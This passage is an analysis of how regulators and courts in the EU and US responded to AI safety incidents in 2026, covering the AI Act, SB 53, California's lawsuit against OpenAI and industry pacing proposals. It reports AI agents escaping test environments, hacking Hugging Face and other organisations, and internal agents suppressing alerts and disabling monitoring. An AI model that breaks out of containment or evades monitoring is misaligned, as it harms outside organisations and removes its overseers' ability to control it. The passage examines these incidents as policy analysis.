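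Further requests concerned incidents in the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026).

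Both companies then supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. By late November the Commission was also asking about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

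### A dispute over testing

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

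In an AI race, a developer could use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months before selling the model. If the exemption covers that period, the Act would restrain the developer only after it had used the model to help build a successor. It would also give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models internal for longer.

### No fine or order so far

Stanciuc reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

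No public evidence shows that any developer has changed its safety practices because of these requests. Even if the replies describe changes, the summer's incidents gave both companies other reasons to contain their models better. The clearest sign of cooperation came before the powers took effect. In May 2026, while the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic has also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The companies may have expected access to become mandatory soon, but they may also have wanted goodwill or European customers.

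OpenAI and Anthropic answered formal questions in the first four months of enforcement. That is too short a period to tell whether the threat of a fine has made their models safer, and nobody outside the companies measured their safety work before August in a way that would allow a comparison. Even a year without incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have become more careful or might have reported less.

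### Lessons from data-protection fines

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a longer enforcement record than the AI Act, dating from 2018. In May 2023, Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine so far, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was only about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, though the law allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had first complained about the transfers in 2013.

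The Irish data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend its transfers of personal data to the United States. Before the deadline, the Commission approved a new arrangement with the United States that allowed the transfers to continue. A political agreement could similarly spare an AI developer from complying with an order under the AI Act.

The Italian case against OpenAI shows how differently orders and fines can work. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. The authority did not issue its €15 million fine until December 2024. OpenAI called the amount nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period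 and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The order changed OpenAI's product within weeks, while the fine took 21 months to impose and stood for 15. But OpenAI's changes took little effort, so the case doesn't show that an order would make a developer accept months of extra safety work. It does suggest that the Commission's power to restrict a model may matter more than its power to fine. The EU's Court of Justice may also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act.

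Fines are also hard to collect from companies with little presence in Europe. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, a total of about €90 million. Clearview has no European office and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission a point of contact but doesn't guarantee that the provider has assets there to seize.

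Enforcement of the AI Act may avoid one weakness of the GDPR, under which the country that hosts a company's European headquarters usually leads the case. For many large technology companies that country is Ireland, which has an economic interest in keeping them. National governments also protected their carmakers. A central AI Office is less subject to these national interests, though the Commission still has to consider trade relations with the United States.

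### How much leverage the European market gives

Access to European customers gives the Commission a stronger threat than the fine alone. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving Europe would cost it $8 billion a year in revenue, while the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. It would lose less by staying and paying the fine, and less still by complying if compliance cost less than the fine. If only 2% of its revenue came from the EU, leaving would cost $800 million a year, which is less than the maximum fine, so the threat of that fine might drive it out.

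Compliance in Europe can also benefit people elsewhere. A developer that tests a model properly for the EU doesn't need to repeat the work before selling it in the United States, and better protection against theft covers the model everywhere. Other safeguards are easier to confine to one region, since a company could block dangerous requests from Europe while answering the same requests from other countries.

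A company can also delay its European release and carry on elsewhere. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU after questions from the Irish data-protection authority, and launched it there in March 2025. Delay may protect Europeans from an untested product, but it doesn't slow the developer's training or reduce the danger to everyone else. As in the race models, a sanction has limited effect if it leaves the main prize untouched. An order to withdraw a model would have even less effect if anyone can download its weights, as with many Chinese models, because the copies would remain in use.

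The EU also needs the models it might restrict. Its companies want AI that can find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and Euronews (2026) describes Brussels as "reduced to negotiating access with the US". If European companies came to depend on a model, the EU's threat to withdraw it from the market would be less credible, because withdrawal would hurt them as well as the developer. The threat is more credible when another company sells a comparable model. Competition between developers may therefore strengthen a regulator that controls access to customers, even though it weakens the developers' own restraint.

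Companies can also try to change the law. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready. The delay shows that the Act's deadlines can move, which may encourage companies to wait instead of complying early. But the amendments left the powers over general-purpose models in place.

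Developers may find it easier to influence the standards than the Act. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported that leading AI companies were pressing for industry-led safety standards in September 2026. The Commission has good reason to listen to developers, who know their models better than it does. But if they persuade it to accept superficial tests, they can satisfy the Act without making their models much safer, as the carmakers did with laboratory tests.

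## The United States: state laws, an investigation of OpenAI and voluntary federal pledges

American laws written for frontier AI come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about safety plans, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has mostly asked companies for voluntary pledges. Both approaches carry much smaller penalties than Europe's, so the American record mainly shows how companies behave when they have little reason to fear fines.

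### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty of a large developer | Deadline |
|---|---|
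| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
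| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days |
| Tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

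SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check what the companies disclose (Ziosi, 2026). The weakness of this approach is that a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. It can also weaken its plan later if it publishes the new version and a justification, though publication at least lets employees, customers and rivals see the change.

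The legislature noted that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. The main change for them is that breaking a published promise can now lead to a penalty.

The law deals with internal models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer's plan must cover the risks of models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

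Ziosi notes that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also planned an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

### Fines worth minutes of revenue

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with revenue of over $40 billion a year, takes in that much in about 13 minutes. Anthropic does so in about eight minutes at its July 2026 rate. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the latter equal to about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

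In the earlier example, a developer would gain $500 million from an early release. Even if that developer were certain to be caught, California would have to prove 500 separate violations, each at the maximum penalty, to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI in 2026, roughly $390 million, is also less than the gain, but it is hundreds of times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

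Small fines and publicity deterred companies in other industries, and a lawsuit under SB 53 would also be public. However, incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. A developer that reports an incident may therefore avoid the embarrassment that makes small penalties effective. The legislature kept the reports confidential because a detailed report could help someone attack the company or the public.

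SB 53 also does not let the state block a release or order a model's withdrawal, so a developer that considers its lead worth billions can pay the penalty and keep the lead.

### Concessions to the bill's opponents

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns".

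| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
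| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. Industry groups therefore helped to shape the sanctions before anyone had broken the law. The race models and laboratory experiments did not include this possibility.

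The cut in the maximum penalty probably mattered least. OpenAI takes in $10 million, the original maximum, in a little over two hours, so even that penalty would not have deterred a valuable release. Losing the audits and the wider definition of an incident mattered more because it left the state with fewer ways to find out what developers were doing.

The whistleblower rules have similar gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learns of a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

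If an employee who qualifies shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, although rewards worked well in the cartel experiments.

### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

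The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk has to involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Unsupervised cyberattacks are among the conduct the law addresses, but this one did far too little damage to qualify.

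A fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident may not qualify, because it happened during an evaluation and escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. A later discovery comes closer to the definition. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents had deceived the company and how much added risk this showed.

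Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, criticized Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Earlier drafts of SB 53 are a better comparison than SB 1047 because they show that legislators considered counting more incidents that caused no actual harm, then decided against it. Regulators can learn from near misses with the least harm. Weil's plan for punitive damages also depends on near misses coming to light before a catastrophe.

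### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

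Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

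OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. But a common problem can still result from carelessness. A regulator with limited staff has to start with one company, and a successful case against OpenAI would also warn its rivals.

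The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion. Because the total depends on how judges count violations, it is hard for a developer to calculate an expected penalty.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous, Boone reports. The basic economic condition for deterrence requires taking away the gain. That is difficult here because OpenAI as a whole is losing money, and much of what a developer gains from rushing a test is a better position in the race, which a court would have trouble valuing.

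The most powerful remedy may be the court order Bonta is seeking, which would require OpenAI to change its practices. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, notes that Bonta blames a lack of proper safeguards for the incident. If a judge ordered OpenAI to meet specific conditions before testing dangerous models, the company could not treat penalties as a business expense. It would also have to meet those conditions during research, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the judge would first have to decide what adequate containment means, and OpenAI knows more about that than the court does.

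Bonta's claim of deception could also make voluntary promises enforceable. If a company tells the public it has strong safeguards and then ignores its own policies, a state can sue it for misleading people even if no AI law required the safeguards. The danger is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less.

Companies may also disclose less if their disclosures can be used against them. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both were useful to other developers and to the public. SB 53 encourages extra disclosure but has no equivalent of a cartel leniency programme. Any leniency would have to depend on full cooperation. If the complaint is right, OpenAI was not forthcoming and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information",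 blog posts and redacted messages.

Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to users of ChatGPT. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames this harm on the defendants' "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". The department also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability would fall on the person who makes the company's decisions, but Altman could probably afford to pay more than most executives, and a civil judgment carries no prison term.

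### Pledges to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Duball describes the accord as self-regulatory, and it has no penalties of its own.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check.

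The independent auditors under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program checked companies' management systems and were easy to satisfy. An AI auditor who only confirms that a safety team exists would be just as easy to satisfy. Auditors would be more useful if they could test models themselves and report serious failures to someone with power over the company, as America's nuclear operators can.

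The accord has one advantage over a promise by a single company. All three leading American developers have agreed to the same steps by the same date, so none has to fear that it alone will pay for auditors. That could be enough to get them to take cheap precautions. It is much less likely to get them to delay a release for long, because a company that broke its word would gain more and face no penalty under the accord.

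The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, could act against a company that misrepresented how it was keeping the pledges, and this gives them some legal weight. But the agency would be punishing only the false statement about safety, so a company could avoid a penalty by openly withdrawing from the accord. Duball mentions reports of an escalating FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

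### Punishing a company for setting limits

The federal government has also acted against a developer that tried to limit the use of its models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military contracts.

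The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the conflicting court rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

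The government could reasonably object to a supplier that might interfere with its software during a military operation. It could also have bought from another company without designating Anthropic a risk. The designation makes restraint more expensive for any developer that wants government business, because a rival that accepts all lawful uses can take the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, this raises the payoff for a company that does not restrain itself.

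So far Anthropic has gone to court rather than give in to the punishment. Its revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, so it could afford to lose some government work. A smaller developer might have backed down. The effect on other companies is harder to see, since a developer that decides not to ask for similar limits would have no reason to announce it.

The states have little influence over such disputes. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Congress could also override the law entirely.

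### Proposals for binding rules

Legislators have proposed stronger rules, including a bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in Congress and California's AB 1 and SB 27. OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Hugging Face incident revealed gaps that give a fair idea of which changes would help and what drawbacks each would have.

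Requiring developers to report near misses would be the easiest improvement. Ziosi recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A small office could manage even 80 reports from one developer, and there are few frontier developers, so a broad definition probably wouldn't bury officials in trivial reports. Enforcement would be harder, because a developer could fail to report an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

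Independent audits would reduce that problem. The objections are that auditors have no settled standard to apply and that companies would have to give them access to valuable secrets. The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, leaving several years to develop standards. That delay seems long given how fast AI is developing, though the White House accord may now lead to audits sooner without a law.

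A power to stop a dangerous release would do the most to change a developer's incentives, but it is also the power most likely to cause harm if officials misuse it or misjudge a model. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi likewise warns that acting early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for later rules, so weak incident reporting undermines the main argument for starting with transparency.

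A shortage of experts also constrains all these proposals. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic, and one of the advisers OpenAI. Regulators and the companies they oversee are recruiting from the same small group, and the companies can pay far more.

### Changes before any penalty

OpenAI made several changes after July without waiting for a court. It told Boone and other reporters that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It also notified affected organisations. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

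The request came before Bonta announced his investigation, so the investigation cannot have prompted it, although OpenAI may have expected one. Public exposure is a more likely cause. OpenAI also had practical reasons to improve its safeguards, because the agents had compromised its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and customers might hesitate to trust agents that OpenAI could not contain.

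A company's support for a stronger law is weaker evidence that it has changed its views. The company gives up little until the law passes, and a law that binds every developer removes the fear that a more careless rival will gain an advantage. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should therefore support such a law, but so might a company that wanted to help write a law it could no longer prevent. A company's comments on specific amendments would be more revealing than its general support.

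The formal investigation has had less visible influence on OpenAI's conduct, and Bonta complains that the company obstructed it. The investigation's clearest result is the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which appeared in the complaint. The subpoena may also have contributed to some of OpenAI's later safety work, but no one can tell from the company's public statements how much of that work was due to the subpoena and how much to bad publicity.

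Exposure and the prospect of new rules have therefore changed more than fines have in this case, mainly because no court had penalized OpenAI over the incident by early December. The case does not show that a large penalty would fail. OpenAI's changes to containment, monitoring and disclosure were also fairly easy to make, and the company did not announce that it would train its next model more slowly.

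## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Between June and November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed a slower pace of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed some of their own training, but by early December the companies had announced no joint limit on how fast they would improve their models.

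### From a conditional offer to public agreement

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

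According to Felstead, Anthropic expected to slow or suspend its work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, but it did not offer to stop alone. Well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic argued that without these conditions, a pause would only change which company was in front.

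Some outsiders took this for marketing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Giansiracusa, another critic, thought the growing share of AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful.

The worry became harder to dismiss on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the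 technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

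Dario Amodei's main rivals answered within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman's reply, which Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*, contained one specific promise, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have.

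Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed setting standards together before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026) reported that Altman had hinted at a coordinated safety plan in an interview published on the day of the essay. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

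On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for legislation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later.

### What would slow down, and who would check

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have been useless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

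His September plan has three steps. First, each company brings in outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, who work alongside its staff, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators, without waiting for anyone else.

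The September essay left open what the limit would be. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says Amodei had considered two methods. A government could cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or it could block any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. In November he chose the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer. A qualified agency would be in charge and could block training runs as well as releases. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls this close to a licence to train.

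Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a version of this for itself and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The rule mainly guards against a sudden acceleration. If a company produces a new model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 11%, but if AI research became so fast that a new generation took two weeks, the same wait would double the time between generations.

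OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits could rise as safety measures are shown to work. But it specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, according to Parekh. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has said who should have the power to stop them both, though the two companies agree on the direction.

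Anthropic's position has changed too. In June it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements are compatible, since a company can think a condition will never be met and still promise to act if it is. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would notice the change in emphasis.

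### How far China's developers are behind

Amodei accepts that companies in democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China. If they did, he writes, Chinese projects that do not hold back would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

Suppose the American lead is six months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones continue as before. After a year, the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, the Chinese have made twelve, and the lead is gone. Slowing more sharply uses up the lead sooner. Either way, the Americans gain six months of extra time, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. American companies can't gain that much time by agreeing among themselves unless their lead is much longer or China cooperates.

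Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. According to the website tokenfeed, it has also sketched a future in which the United States closes loopholes in its chip export controls, outlaws the copying of models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips and exports that Amodei supports for this purpose. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

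Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. The controls could give China a reason to bargain, but they could also convince its government that a slowdown is really meant to keep China behind. So far Amodei can point only to modest progress, such as an incident-reporting hotline between the two governments.

The six-month calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Arbel and Tokson's account of how quickly DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 suggests that it does. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, they would slow down when American companies did, and the lead would last longer than its length in months implies. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, and it would weaken as Chinese developers got better at finding new methods themselves.

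### What the companies have done alone

Both leading companies have slowed some of their own work, even though they say doing so alone is too risky for any developer. Altman said the July incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after its agents escaped from another test environment. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although its losses would have made a sale difficult anyway.

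Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

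METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model that arrives six weeks earlier can handle tasks about 27% longer. Anthropic therefore gave up enough for customers to notice, but probably not enough for a rival to win the market. In practice, a developer seems able to hold back alone for a short time, at least if it is in the lead or has just had an embarrassing accident, although the prisoner's dilemma suggests that it would not hold back at all. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in not training more agents that it couldn't contain.

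Written promises to pause explain little of this on their own. Anthropic had dropped its promise in February. OpenAI's safety policy still pledges to stop development at a "critical" level of risk until the company has better controls. Nolan writes that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month. Its later pauses might be what the pledge requires or an ordinary response to a security breach. A promise is hard to enforce if the company that made it also decides whether its conditions apply.

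The US government imposed delays of its own that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. The companies complied even though rivals might have gained from the delay. But the restrictions limited access to the models, not training, so the developers could keep improving them internally.

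### When restraint is a conspiracy

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification.

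A joint pause closely resembles a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Suppose a six-month pause cost customers $2 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected damage from accidents. A court that applied the per se rule would not consider the prevented damage.

The companies might lose under the rule of reason too. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges may weigh a benefit to competition, but they will not usually accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might make an exception for AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's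 lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation.

The risk depends on how the cooperation is designed. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies its rivals, which then pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The same reasoning applies to milder forms of cooperation (see table).

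| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests, with each company free to act on the results as it likes | Low | Nobody agrees to sell less |
| Warnings about accidents and security flaws | Low | Rivals learn about dangers, not business plans |
| Exchange of release dates or training plans | Higher | Rivals could match each other's pace without a formal pact |
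| Each company pauses by its own decision | Low | Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Intermediate | One company's failed test limits another's output |
| A formal pact to pause | High | A court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A pause that a statute requires | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

For a pause to work, the pact needs firm commitments, notice to the other members, verification and consequences for cheating. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists, so a vague pact is legally safer, though easier to break.

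### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, on behalf of a larger class of customers. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that these direct competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They argue that this reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

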